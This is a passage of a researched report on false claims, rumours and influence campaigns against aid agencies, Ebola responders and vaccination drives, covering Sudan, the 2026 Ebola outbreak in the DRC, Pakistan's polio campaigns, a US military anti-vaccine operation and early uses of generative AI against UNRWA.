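Few of the false claims about aid organisations have a known organiser. One exception is the AI-assisted campaign against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which investigators traced to a marketing firm. The Canadian Red Cross called the Jasper campaign coordinated, but the IFRC does not identify who ran it in its account. In Sudan, it is often clear which side an accusation favours but not who first made it. CDAC Network has since tried to trace the networks involved, in a project described in its *Flooding the zone*.

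Some organisers care more about income than about the war. ACAPS summarises an investigation by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports into more than 50 Facebook pages run from Indonesia. The pages reused hate speech and war propaganda from TikTok for Sudanese audiences and earned money from subscriptions and viewers' gifts. This is disinformation by the ICRC's definition if the operators knew the material was false.

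Much of the anger at aid agencies involves no falsehood. On 16 July 2026, WFP posted on X about cash assistance for hungry families in Sudan. Twenty-one of the 22 comments were critical, and many said the payments had stopped in February. One asked, "Why lie?" Insecurity Insight treats the comments as dissatisfaction with interrupted aid, not as an attempt to discredit WFP.

Complaints of this kind were also the most common criticism earlier in the year. Insecurity Insight's *The aid never reaches those in need* (2026) examined 1,907 comments from Sudan posted between 19 January and 8 March, and found only about 4.5 per cent of them negative. Most of the criticism of local NGOs came from people who had read about programmes online but had never seen them where they lived. Some commenters alleged corruption, and any particular allegation may be true or false.

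As with the peacekeepers, real grievances make false claims easier to believe. When people looted a UN food warehouse in Goma in 2025, many commenters defended the looters, saying that displaced people were starving while food sat in storage. A few also accused aid organisations of serving Rwanda or M23. Correcting that accusation would not explain why the food had not been distributed.

### What happens when an agency says little

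Many agencies protect their neutrality by describing attacks without naming the attackers, because an armed group that they publicly blame may punish staff who still work in its territory. As a result, readers may think the agencies are shielding the attackers.

On 20 July 2023 in Khartoum, a group stopped a convoy carrying medical supplies for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), assaulted staff, threatened to kill a driver and stole a vehicle. MSF called the attackers "armed men" in its statement. Insecurity Insight's *Designation of MSF Attackers as “Armed Men” Criticised by SAF Supporters* (2023) analysed 204 Facebook comments, mostly from men who supported the army and assumed that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were responsible. Ninety-two per cent of the comments were negative, mainly because MSF had not named the RSF. Thirty-one users said MSF deserved the attack, 19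 made threats and 13 claimed that it collaborated with the RSF. Only one user appeared to know why humanitarian organisations avoid naming attackers.

Similar wording drew a different reaction in the DRC. On 1 May 2026 an MSF team was caught in crossfire when members of the Wazalendo, militias hostile to M23, quarrelled at a checkpoint over whether to let it pass. In its own post, MSF said its staff were safe and called on all armed groups to respect aid work, without naming the Wazalendo. Only one of the 31 comments was critical. Five other posts named the Wazalendo, and about a quarter of their 22 comments criticised MSF, some by accusing it of working with M23. Insecurity Insight suggests MSF's framing helped, but people who comment on MSF's page may like MSF more.

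Saying nothing carries a different risk. The first public posts about the killings in Kakumba appeared eight days after they happened, and the Red Cross in the DRC posted its statement only after ten days. By then commenters were claiming that the dead were rebels, and readers had had no official account to check this against. The village's remoteness may explain part of the delay.

In 2023 Insecurity Insight advised agencies in Sudan to avoid public statements that could start a political discussion. The CDAC Network argues that "silence is not neutral", because hostile groups fill the gap, and wants agencies to have clear rules for when and how to answer sensitive rumours. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agency can quickly confirm who was hurt, what work they were doing and whether they wore the emblem without saying who attacked them.

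Even a quick statement from an aid organisation may not reach the people who see the accusation. In the 2025 Congolese sample, aid organisations published about 32 per cent of the posts but received 9 per cent of the comments, while 84 per cent of comments on posts that mentioned aid appeared under news outlets' articles. Comments on local NGOs' posts were the most favourable, with 48 per cent positive and about 10 per cent negative, but those posts reached roughly 42,000 users, compared with more than 13 million for the national media.

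## How have false claims hit vaccination drives and epidemic responses?

Medical teams need more trust than food convoys do because they put drops into healthy children's mouths, take feverish people to tents where their families cannot follow, or bury the dead in sealed bags. Since 2019, false claims that undermine this trust have come from frightened neighbours, a man who staged a scene in a Pakistani hospital, and the US military.

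### Why medical missions are exposed

Parents never see the illness a vaccine prevents, and the harm from refusing it is almost as hard to see. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, and it may come months after the family turned the vaccinators away. But parents readily notice a fever on the evening of the visit. In a campaign that reaches millions of children, thousands will fall ill that week for unrelated reasons, and each case can look like proof that the vaccine is poison.

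Ebola is so deadly that people see the deaths themselves, and many happen inside the clinic. In 2019 people attacked an Ebola treatment centre that MSF ran in the DRC. In Michigan Public's *Why are people attacking Ebola clinics?* (2026), Micaela Serafini, president of MSF's Swiss section, explains that the attackers thought the staff were killing everyone who came in. Very many patients did die there, but the staff were not killing them.

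Ebola symptoms can also take up to three weeks to appear. A woman who catches Ebola while washing her brother's body for burial may feel well for days afterwards. By the time she falls ill, a curse or a health worker's visit can seem as likely a cause as the washing.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The Congolese authorities declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. It began in Ituri, an eastern gold-mining province that has had decades of armed conflict. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Zaire virus that the licensed Ebola vaccine targets. Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine at the outset and still had none in late October, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The response therefore depends on isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely, and families can obstruct all three.

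By 2 December there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) counted 1.5 times as many cases as West Africa had at the same stage, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026). Nigeria and Kenya contained the cases that reached them, so the virus was still spreading only in the DRC.

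In a video that drew more than 41,000 likes on X, a woman who claimed to be in the DRC falsely said there was no Ebola, according to AFP's *'No Ebola here'* (2026). The charity ActionAid estimated in June that nearly one person in three in Ituri did not believe the disease was real. Others accepted that people were dying but blamed witchcraft. In Mongbwalu, a mining town near the centre of the outbreak, residents spoke of a coffin that killed people. DW's *How disinformation in Congo is worsening Ebola epidemic* (2026) reports another rumour, that aid workers spread the virus through their vehicles' antennas.

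Some claims accused responders of seeking profit. When health workers would not hand over infectious bodies, many families suspected them of trafficking the organs. According to the "Ebola business" story, officials and aid organisations had invented the disease, or brought it in, to attract money. Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Ebola Response* records that commenters were already using the phrase regularly during a smaller outbreak in 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *False Ebola claims run wild as Congo outbreak worsens* (2026) describes a version in which the outbreak was invented to gain access to minerals, including gold.

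After the US embassy stopped processing visas in May, some commenters alleged that the US government had made up the outbreak to keep Congolese people away from the football World Cup. People also sent private WhatsApp messages accusing President Tshisekedi and Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a virologist known for helping to discover Ebola, of plotting to wipe out the population of the east. Balobaki Check, a fact-checking organisation in Kinshasa, looked for evidence of the plot and found none.

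The rumours changed as the epidemic grew. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told China Daily that some communities had at first taken Ebola for a conspiracy or a new tactic of the armed groups (*Misinformation emerges as major obstacle in DRC Ebola fight*, 2026). By late July fewer people believed this in the worst-hit areas, where many had presumably seen the disease for themselves. But people still claimed that someone was spreading the virus for money, or that treatment centres and handwashing were meant to infect them.

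The World Health Organization (WHO) monitors such talk across the continent through the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA). WHO uses "infodemic" to mean the flood of information, true and false, that comes with an epidemic. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026) found the "Ebola business" story highly visible in the DRC and also present in Kenya and Nigeria. In Kenya, people argued mainly about isolation centres and alleged agreements with the United States, and the debate moved from health to sovereignty and political trust. Elsewhere, some comments treated Congolese people and Ugandans as carriers of the disease. The report also includes reasonable questions, such as how treatment works and what happens to patients who recover, so not every topic in it is a false claim.

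Nobody has publicly traced the main Ebola claims to an organiser. Christopher Nehring, a disinformation researcher who co-wrote a report on the outbreak, told DW that versions of the same stories appear in every health emergency. "Rumour" and "misinformation" therefore fit the evidence better than "disinformation", the word in DW's headline.

### Burned tents and attacked burial teams

The first arson attack came six days after the declaration. On 21 May a local footballer died of Ebola at the hospital in Rwampara, near Ituri's capital, Bunia, and the staff refused to release his body. His parents insisted that he had died of typhoid and was safe to bury. Protesters threw projectiles at the hospital and burned isolation tents run by the medical charity ALIMA. Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026) counts six burned tents, while AFP reports two. The protesters injured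 a health worker, and six patients fled, three of them confirmed to have Ebola. Health workers later found all six. The communication minister first posted that nobody had fled, then had to correct himself.

Isolation tents at Mongbwalu's general hospital burned on the night of 22–23 May. Of the 28 suspected patients there, 13 went missing by the hospital director's first count and 18 by later counts. Insecurity Insight describes unidentified attackers who came at night, while DW describes an angry crowd that demanded the bodies of its dead and then set fire to an MSF tent, after which MSF withdrew its staff. Insecurity Insight also mentions a second attack in the town within days, which may explain some of the difference between the accounts.

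In late May, a patient's relatives in Bunia also "almost beat to death" workers carrying out a safe burial, AFP reports. Villagers elsewhere threatened to call in armed rebels and forced a burial team to leave, according to allAfrica.

The best-documented link between a rumour and an attack comes from a cemetery in Bunia in early June. Four Red Cross volunteers had come to bury an Ebola victim when people in the crowd began to say that the coffin was empty and urged them to open it. The volunteers tried to explain the danger. One of them, Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, told the BBC that attackers punched him and hit him with spades and machetes, and that he heard people say Ebola did not exist and the aid workers had come for money (ADF, 2026). Two of the four had to be flown to Kinshasa. Welo heard the false claims at the scene, whereas in most other cases outsiders inferred them later.

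Public posts gave little warning of some attacks. In May aid workers reported threats to burn health centres in Butembo, a city in North Kivu. Insecurity Insight searched public posts on Facebook and X, found no such threats, and suggested that incitement might be spreading in closed groups. WhatsApp groups in the eastern DRC can have thousands of members, and ActionAid's country director said voice notes pass through entire groups very quickly. On 6 July unidentified attackers set fire to part of an Ebola treatment centre in Butembo, according to Xinhua's *Attacks leave 45 Ebola response, aid workers wounded in DRC* (2026). Nobody has shown that messages in such groups prompted the attack.

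The violence continued into the autumn. Schneid (2026), in *Angry Mobs Are Attacking Health Workers in Congo*, reports that a crowd including patients' relatives stormed Nyakunde Hospital in Ituri on 15 July and threw stones. On 24 October, protesters in Bafwasende, in Tshopo province, killed a nurse checking a possible Ebola case and severely injured a colleague. Santos (2026), in *Nurse Killed Over Ebola Rumour in Congo*, blames a false rumour. The UN's Ebola coordinator called for an investigation but gave no motive, so the link between the rumour and the attack is tentative.

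### How many attacks?

The published totals differ because they count different things. By 8 July the UN humanitarian office, OCHA, had recorded 76 security incidents in three provinces, which injured 45 people. This total covers other aid workers as well as Ebola teams. Ten days later the Congolese authorities had counted "at least a dozen" attacks on health facilities and health workers, according to ABC News' *Safety fears limit Ebola response in Congo* (2026). The Red Cross counted 11 violent incidents against its own people in the first 100 days, which injured 12 volunteers.

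The most widely quoted figures come from a UN briefing on 21 August. Health Policy Watch's *Violence Against Ebola Responders Mounts in DRC as Red Cross Condemns Attacks* (2026) reports that Julien Harneis, the UN coordinator, told reporters there had been more than 260 attacks on health workers in the DRC in six months, and that eight health workers had died in them. allAfrica instead gives 260 as the number of workers attacked, which is a different measure because one attack can have several victims. In both versions the six months began in February, almost three months before the outbreak, so the figures cannot all refer to Ebola.

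Health workers in the DRC were also under attack well before the latest Ebola outbreak. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a count of 325 attacks on health care in 2025, mostly in the east and nearly triple the number for 2024. That is about 160 every six months. If the 2025 and 2026 counts used similar methods, violence did rise in 2026, but from an already high level that owed much to armed groups and government soldiers. Attackers also killed more than 25 health workers during the Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020, and Insecurity Insight recorded 49 arson attacks on Ebola facilities.

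Many of the people who turned against the response in 2026 had real grievances. Burial rules stopped families from touching their dead. Doctors in Ituri lit a fire outside a treatment centre because their pay was late, an incident that could easily be miscounted as a result of rumours. People also remembered the outbreak of 2018–2020, when aid workers were accused of widespread sexual abuse. Other attacks had no apparent connection to beliefs about Ebola. In early December, armed attackers killed two men who were carrying supplies for the response, according to ABC News' *Ebola relief supply workers killed in Congo armed attack, WHO chief says* (2026), which attributes the danger to general insecurity.

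False beliefs can also help the virus spread without any violence. Patients who think the clinic will kill them arrive late or die at home, and families who distrust contact tracers don't give them names. In the eight weeks to early December, health teams followed up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, below the 95 per cent target. WHO attributes the shortfall to fear in the community, but also to insecurity, displacement, poor mobile coverage and a lack of money and transport.

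### The staged polio video in Peshawar, 2019

Many Pakistani parents already distrusted vaccinators, partly because the CIA had used a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. On 22 April 2019, at the start of a national polio campaign, pupils at a school on the edge of Peshawar, in the north-west, complained of feeling sick after taking the oral vaccine.

A video from a hospital then began to circulate. In it, a man standing among a group of schoolboys tells the camera that the vaccine has made them ill. The boys look well until he tells them to lie down, and then they drop onto the beds and pretend to be unconscious. Anyone who watches from the beginning can easily see that the scene is staged, but many people will have heard about the clip without seeing it, or will have seen it while already worried about their own children.

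The story spread through social media and television, and mosques broadcast warnings. Parents rushed children to hospital within hours, with reported totals ranging from about 25,000 to 45,000. Doctors found no poisoning. In the village of Mashokhel, a crowd of several hundred set fire to the health centre. Police arrested the man in the video.

Over the next few days, gunmen elsewhere in Pakistan killed a vaccinator and two police officers guarding polio teams, and the government suspended the campaign. Hundreds of thousands of families refused the drops, although published totals vary. Pakistan recorded 147 cases of wild polio in 2019, up from 12 in 2018. The panic cannot explain the whole increase, because sewage tests had found the virus in several cities before April.

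### The US military's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

The US Department of Defense is the most fully documented organiser of false claims against vaccination drives and epidemic responses. From spring 2020 to spring 2021, it ran a covert campaign to discredit Chinese medical supplies, especially Sinovac's COVID-19 vaccine. Reuters journalists Chris Bing and Joel Schechtman exposed the campaign in June 2024 after interviewing more than two dozen American officials and contractors.

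The US military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, ran at least 300 fake Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Filipinos. Many posts carried the hashtag #ChinaAngVirus, which means "China is the virus", and portrayed Chinese masks and vaccines as useless or dangerous. Accounts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East claimed that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden. The military wanted to weaken the influence China was gaining by promising vaccines to poorer countries. American diplomats in South-East Asia objected, but the military overruled them.

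Social media executives raised concerns about the campaign with the Biden administration, which banned it in spring 2021. A Pentagon spokeswoman later defended such work as a response to China's false claims that the United States had started the pandemic. China did spread such claims, but they had no bearing on whether Filipinos should take the Sinovac vaccine.

Nobody has measured how many people the campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and a former health secretary, Esperanza Cabral, believed that the campaign had contributed to unnecessary deaths. But doses were scarce that spring, and Filipinos were already wary of vaccines because of a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine. Sinovac's vaccine reached the country only in March 2021, shortly before the campaign ended, so most of the posts appeared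 before it was available, though they could still have hardened opinion against it.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is a research consortium, led from Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, that develops genetically modified mosquitoes to reduce the number that carry malaria. Its field trials need villagers' consent even though it treats no one, and its benefits would be as hard to see as a vaccine's. It released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana in 2019 and made another small release in August 2025. The authorities suspended the work within days. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project and ordered the destruction of its samples.

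By then social media users had long accused the project of spreading disease, making people infertile and using Africans as test subjects for Bill Gates. Supporters of Russia and of Burkina Faso's military government helped spread the claims. In February 2024 the US State Department accused African Initiative, a Russian news agency active in the country, of planning disinformation about Western health projects in Africa. That accusation came from Russia's rival, eighteen months before the suspension, and does not show that the agency organised this campaign. No public evidence identifies a single organiser.

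It is equally unclear how much the false claims influenced the decision. The military government was already tightening its control over foreign-funded organisations. Burkinabè campaigners had also argued for years that modified mosquitoes could irreversibly affect the environment and that villagers had not properly consented. Those objections are legitimate, whatever their scientific merits.

### Rumour, hoax and state operation

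The damage in these cases did not depend on how much money or skill was behind the claim. One man made the Peshawar video with the help of a few boys, and it sent large numbers of schoolchildren to hospital in an afternoon. It appeared on the day parents had to decide whether to accept the vaccine drops, and it claimed to show the harm they already feared. The Pentagon used a specialist unit and hundreds of accounts, but nobody can say with confidence what its campaign achieved.

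Intent is hardest to establish in the Peshawar case. The man in the video plainly staged the scene, but he may have wanted to stop the vaccinations, to dramatise an illness he believed was real, or to cause a stir. Wanting to stop the vaccinations would make the clip disinformation under any definition. If he believed the vaccine was harmful, he fabricated the scene to support a false belief.

The origin of a claim affects what can be done about it. Investigators used IP addresses and browser data to link more than 150 of the American accounts to Tampa, and the platform, by then renamed X, deleted the network. A story about a coffin that kills people has no such network behind it to delete. However, a state operation does lasting damage of its own when it is exposed, because the exposure confirms a conspiracy theory. A foreign government did lie to Filipinos about a vaccine, so they now have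 good reason to suspect that one might.

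## Do the false claims cause the attacks and refusals?

Many of the people who attacked Ebola teams or turned vaccinators away believed false things about them. Many also had good reasons to be angry, and commentators disagree about whether the false beliefs or the anger mattered more.

According to the misinformation explanation, people who would otherwise have cooperated become hostile because of false claims. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Cases Climb 25%* (2026) states as fact that misinformation "continues to drive attacks on responders". Insecurity Insight says more cautiously that rumours "may translate into incitement to violence".

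The grievance explanation holds that people are hostile because of what governments, companies and aid agencies have done to them. In *Ebola outbreak*, a June 2026 essay in The New Humanitarian, Shamasunder, Dhillon and Mombouli call the epidemic "a crisis of history, not misinformation". They accept that the rumours are false. But people in the eastern DRC have watched outsiders arrive to fight one disease while their children went untreated for malaria. Foreign governments have cut the aid that paid for basic care, and some have offered medicine in exchange for minerals. The suspicion that the response serves somebody else's interests therefore has a historical basis, which correcting the rumour does not change.

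The sociologist Robert Dingwall goes further in Social Science Space's *‘Misinformation’ and the Control of Ebola* (2026), arguing that some resistance to Ebola control involves no false belief. The Mossi of Burkina Faso believe a proper funeral reunites the dead with their ancestors, so a family may knowingly risk infection to hold one. Dingwall found no anthropological work from Ituri, the outbreak area, so it is uncertain whether families there reason the same way.

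People close to the violence often blame fear. Julien Harneis, the UN's Ebola coordinator, described "angry young men who start throwing stones at their object of fear, the ambulance" (allAfrica's *Violence Against Healthcare Workers in DRC Hampers Ebola Response* (2026)). His account fits both explanations, because either a false claim or a bad memory can make people afraid of an ambulance.

### What each explanation predicts

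If the misinformation explanation is right, a village that has heard that burial teams sell organs should be more hostile than a village with the same history of massacres and neglect that hasn't heard it. The hostility should begin after the story arrives, and a convincing correction should reduce it. If the grievance explanation is right, the two villages should be about equally hostile. A correction should change little, while better treatment should win cooperation even from people who still believe the story.

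Shamasunder and colleagues report a similar case from Guinea, where two of them worked on the Ebola response of 2014–2016. Responders sent anthropologists to listen, asked opposition politicians for support and redesigned burials with local people. Enough residents then cooperated, including some who may still have doubted that Ebola existed. This is the recollection of people who helped run the programme, and they had no comparison group.

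Both explanations predict that people who believe false claims will be more hostile than people who don't, so finding such a link does not show which explanation is right. Both can also be partly right. Grievance may make people believe a rumour, and the rumour may then affect whom they attack. In that case, a correction could protect a particular burial team, but people would still be angry, and another rumour could direct that anger at someone else.

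### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

The best measurements of how damaging stories affect medical missions come from cases in which the central story was true. In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad. It hoped to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The health workers Afridi hired did not know this. The Guardian revealed the ruse that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used it to support claims that vaccinators were CIA spies and that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

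Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured what happened next. They used survey records for 18,795 young children in 115 districts, and counted a child as vaccinated only if an interviewer had seen it on the vaccination card. Parents usually decide about the first polio dose within three months of birth. Children born after July 2011 were therefore fully exposed to the news, and those born more than three months before it served as the comparison. For each district, the economists used the vote share of an Islamist coalition in the 2008 election to estimate how readily parents would hear and believe the Taliban. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

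effect = (change in vaccination where Islamist support was high) − (change where it was low)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage. The method assumes that vaccination would otherwise have followed similar trends in both kinds of district, and the trends before July 2011 are consistent with that.

Vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. Polio also rose, and an increase of one standard deviation in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 extra cases per district, enough to double the average. Supply does not explain the fall in vaccination, since vaccination drives were no less intense in districts with strong Islamist support. Fear of attack probably does not explain it either, because the sample includes only children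 born before July 2012, when the Taliban began its campaign of killing health workers.

These results show that information can change behaviour on a large scale, as the misinformation explanation requires. But the most damaging information was accurate, so fact-checkers could not have corrected it. The Taliban stepped up their propaganda as soon as the news broke, so the estimate combines the effects of the true story and the false claims. Vaccination fell further among girls than among boys, which suggests that the false claims had an effect of their own. The sterilisation rumour was mainly about girls, whereas fear of spies alone would have given parents no obvious reason to treat daughters differently. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups with an interest in mistrust can magnify the effects of a damaging event.

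A Nigerian case followed a similar course. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic in Kano, a mostly Muslim state, in a trial with 200 children. Eleven died. Pfizer blamed the meningitis, but a panel appointed by the Nigerian government found the company at fault and said it had not obtained informed consent. The Washington Post published the story in December 2000.

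*'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'* (Archibong and Annan, 2021) compares Muslim with non-Muslim mothers, and children born before the Pfizer trial with children born after it became public. Vaccination of Muslim mothers' children fell by 5.1 percentage points for polio and by 8.6 to 9.1 points for measles, tuberculosis and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. These figures rely partly on mothers' own reports, which are less reliable than vaccination cards. Educated mothers accounted for most of the fall, which is evidence against attributing refusal to ignorance. In 2003 religious leaders in five northern states led a boycott of polio vaccination amid false rumours that the vaccine spread HIV and made girls infertile. Some supporters of the boycott cited the Pfizer trial.

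Past abuses may also matter, because distrust can last for generations without a current rumour to sustain it. *On the coloniality of global public health* (Richardson, 2019) describes a study by Lowes and Montero of French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa. Colonial medical teams forced people to undergo lumbar punctures and gave them an arsenic compound that blinded a fifth of patients. Generations later, trust in medicine is lower in places where the campaigns were more intensive.

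### The survey in Beni and Butembo

In *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, Vinck, Pham and colleagues (2019) measured false beliefs directly by surveying 961 adults in Beni and Butembo, two cities in North Kivu. They did the survey in September 2018, a month after the authorities declared the outbreak. Of the respondents, 25.5 per cent thought the outbreak was not real, and larger shares thought someone had fabricated it for money or to destabilise the region. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the survey, 45.9 per cent believed at least one of these false statements and 18.2 per cent believed all of them.

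Only 31.9 per cent of respondents trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and trust in the national government was lower. Those who believed the false statements trusted the government and health professionals less than other respondents did. Overall, 63.3 per cent said they would accept an Ebola vaccine. Respondents who had little trust or believed false claims were less likely to accept it or to seek formal medical care.

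This pattern could arise in at least three ways. A woman may have trusted the clinic until she heard that Ebola was a moneymaking scheme. She may already have distrusted the clinic because nurses once turned her away, which made the story easy to believe. Or years of massacres that the state failed to stop may have made her both suspicious of official stories and unwilling to let officials near her children. In that case, changing her mind about Ebola would not change her answer about the vaccine. A single round of interviews cannot show whether the belief or the distrust came first.

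Of 313 people who gave a reason for refusing the vaccine, 71.5 per cent said it was unsafe and only 12 per cent said they did not need it. Someone who thought Ebola was a hoax would be more likely to say they did not need it, though someone who suspected a plot might well call the vaccine unsafe.

Evidence from Liberia suggests that distrust often comes before belief in false claims. In *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?*, trust in the government was the best predictor of who was misinformed, but this correlation doesn't establish which came first.

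Richardson, who treated Ebola patients and worked on vaccination in Ituri, criticizes the survey for leaving out the history that produced the mistrust. One of his examples concerns Mongbwalu, where attackers burned isolation tents in 2026. Villagers who had refused the vaccine told him that the mining company AngloGold Ashanti paid rebels. The company had in fact paid the warlord who controlled the town. His criticism is strong if anyone uses the survey to blame patients for the epidemic, but it does not refute the link between belief and refusal, since a belief with historical causes can still cause refusals.

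People's answers to interviewers also may not match what they do. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, a survey that covered North Kivu more widely, found that 85 per cent of respondents were willing to be vaccinated, over 20 percentage points more than in the survey by Vinck and colleagues. Yet Richardson reports that most close contacts of Ebola patients declined the vaccine when it was available. His team vaccinated eight people in an Ituri village of more than 200.

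By April 2019, acceptance had reached 82 per cent in Beni but only 38 per cent in Butembo, according to Medical Xpress (2019). In Beni, knowledge about Ebola had risen sharply and new cases had dropped almost to zero. Better knowledge may have helped stop the virus there, but residents may also have come to trust the response because they could see it working.

### Few harmful comments, many attacks

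If false claims online were driving the violence in 2026, people who read Congolese social media should have seen them often. Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) gives figures for comments on Congolese posts about Ebola, from the first six editions of a series of briefings:

| Period in 2026 | Comments analysed | Estimated share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 May | 1,246 | about 6% |
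| 18–24 May | 1,724 | about 3% |
| 25 May–1 June | 3,890 | about 4% |
| 2–8 June | 3,235 | about 3% |
| 9–15 June | 3,282 | about 5% |
| 15–22 June | 4,382 | about 2% |

A comment counted as "harmful" if it explicitly denied the epidemic, repeated the "Ebola business" story, called the virus a bioweapon, spread an anti-aid conspiracy theory or contained hate speech. Analysts read every comment but had no time to code each one formally, so they estimated the shares by searching for the same keywords in every edition. A keyword search misses sarcasm and hints, such as a commenter asking whose pocket the money will reach. It may also count people who quote a rumour to reject it. Insecurity Insight therefore treats the figures as an approximate minimum and thinks the true shares are probably higher.

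The share of harmful comments varied widely by topic. Insecurity Insight's *Ebola, a Disease Created by White People* (2026) found harmful narratives in roughly 30 per cent of comments on posts about funding or case numbers, but in less than 4 per cent of those on posts about the US travel ban. In both June briefings, the analysts described the harmful comments as scattered and uncoordinated. They found one persistent account that mixed old stories about COVID-19 and Ukrainian laboratories with claims about Congolese minerals, but it had only about 100 followers.

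The share of harmful comments was highest before the first arson attack and lowest in a week with six attacks. It fell that week partly because of a surge in comments about football and politics, but the estimated number of harmful comments also fell, from about 160 to about 90. Six periods are too few for a statistical test, but public comments would have been a poor warning system for these attacks.

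In Beni that week, residents who beat two health workers reportedly accused them of inventing the disease for material gain. Armed groups kidnapped five responders elsewhere the same week, but Insecurity Insight reports no such accusation there.

Low figures online do not rule out rumours as a cause of the attacks, because the attackers and the commenters were probably different people. Kinshasa, more than 1,700 kilometres from the epicentre, produced more of the posts than any other area. The dispute over burials that led to the first arson attacks barely appeared on social media. Field researchers from the aid organisation Mercy Corps heard rumours in Mongbwalu and Rwampara that blamed the Hema or Nande ethnic groups for spreading Ebola, which were also much less visible online. The monitoring also misses closed WhatsApp groups, funerals and markets. This is a serious gap, because 88.8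 per cent of the people surveyed in Beni and Butembo in 2018 had received information about Ebola from friends and family.

### Causal studies of violence

The Pakistani and Nigerian studies measured refusals. Attacks are harder to study, and the closest work examines the Ebola response rather than false claims about it. According to Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's summary, Gonzalez-Torres and Esposito (2018) found that attempts to contain Ebola generated civil conflict where people trusted the government less. That supports the grievance explanation, although rumours may also have spread more easily in those areas.

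Research on the Rwandan genocide of 1994 shows that media can cause violence. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, a radio station that urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. Hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others, regardless of how much people there already hated their neighbours. He compared the villages and attributed about a tenth of the violence to the broadcasts. Because RTLM called for killing openly, while the authorities were organising the massacres, his estimate does not show how much violence a rumour about an empty coffin would cause.

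In the DRC in 2026, radio seems to have countered false claims about Ebola rather than spread them. Insecurity Insight reviewed 508 clips from six stations in mid-June and found that broadcasters mentioned such claims only to correct them. Most of the speakers were station staff and invited experts, so the sample shows little about what listeners thought.

### What a sound test would need

Researchers would first have to separate the types of attack. Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response* (2026) reports 31 security incidents in the outbreak's first six months: four armed attacks, 16 assaults on responders and 11 cases in which attackers burned or targeted facilities. In early November, an attack on Cantine-Aloya, in North Kivu, killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and left three health facilities looted and burned. Beliefs about Ebola are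 unlikely to explain a massacre on that scale. They are a much more likely explanation for the attack reported in The Jerusalem Post's *One health worker raising Ebola awareness killed, another wounded in Congo*, in which a group with machetes and batons attacked two health workers accused of contaminating water to spread the virus. Even in that case, the group might have attacked them without the accusation.

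The researchers would also need to know who had heard which claim, and when, before any violence began. That would require repeated interviews in the same households, which would also have to record grievances such as relatives buried without a funeral, past abuse by soldiers or aid workers, and clinics with no medicine. Finally, something unrelated to those grievances would have to determine who heard the claim, as the hills did in Rwanda. Gaps in mobile coverage might work, but only if the villages without a signal were not also the poorest and most neglected.

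An experiment could avoid that problem. Spreading lies about Ebola would be unethical, but health teams cannot reach every village at once, so they could randomly choose what each village receives first. One group would get answers to local rumours, and another would get a remedy for grievances, such as free malaria treatment or burials that relatives help to plan. A third would get both, and a fourth would get the usual response until its turn came. If answers alone reduced refusals, that would support the misinformation explanation. If the remedy reduced refusals even among people who still believed the rumours, that would support the grievance explanation.

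Such a trial could measure refused burials and unnamed contacts, which are common enough to compare between groups of villages. Attacks would be hard to compare this way, because there were only 31 incidents across 67 affected health zones. To study the violence, researchers would have to combine records from several outbreaks, using a single definition of an attack.

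## Where has generative AI been used against missions so far?

Most of the false claims described so far did not need generative AI, and many predate it. To show that someone has used it against a mission, an investigator must establish that the content attacks the mission and that a model produced it. The best evidence that a model produced it comes from the company that runs the model, because the company can look up what its customers asked for. An admission by the person who made the content is nearly as good. A detection program gives only an estimate, and a viewer's feeling that a clip looks artificial is very weak evidence.

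At least one campaign against a humanitarian agency has used generative AI. The Israeli firm STOIC ran it in 2024 against the refugee agency UNRWA, but no published evidence ties a particular post about UNRWA to a model. The best-documented synthetic media from Sudan and the Ebola outbreak shows civilians, fighters or politicians, not peacekeepers or aid workers.

### STOIC and UNRWA

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used fake accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram, a YouTube presence, and websites made to look like those of news outlets or activist groups. It presented the accounts as belonging to Jewish students, African Americans and worried citizens in the United States and Canada. It used them to attack UNRWA, Muslims in Canada, Qatari investment and pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities.

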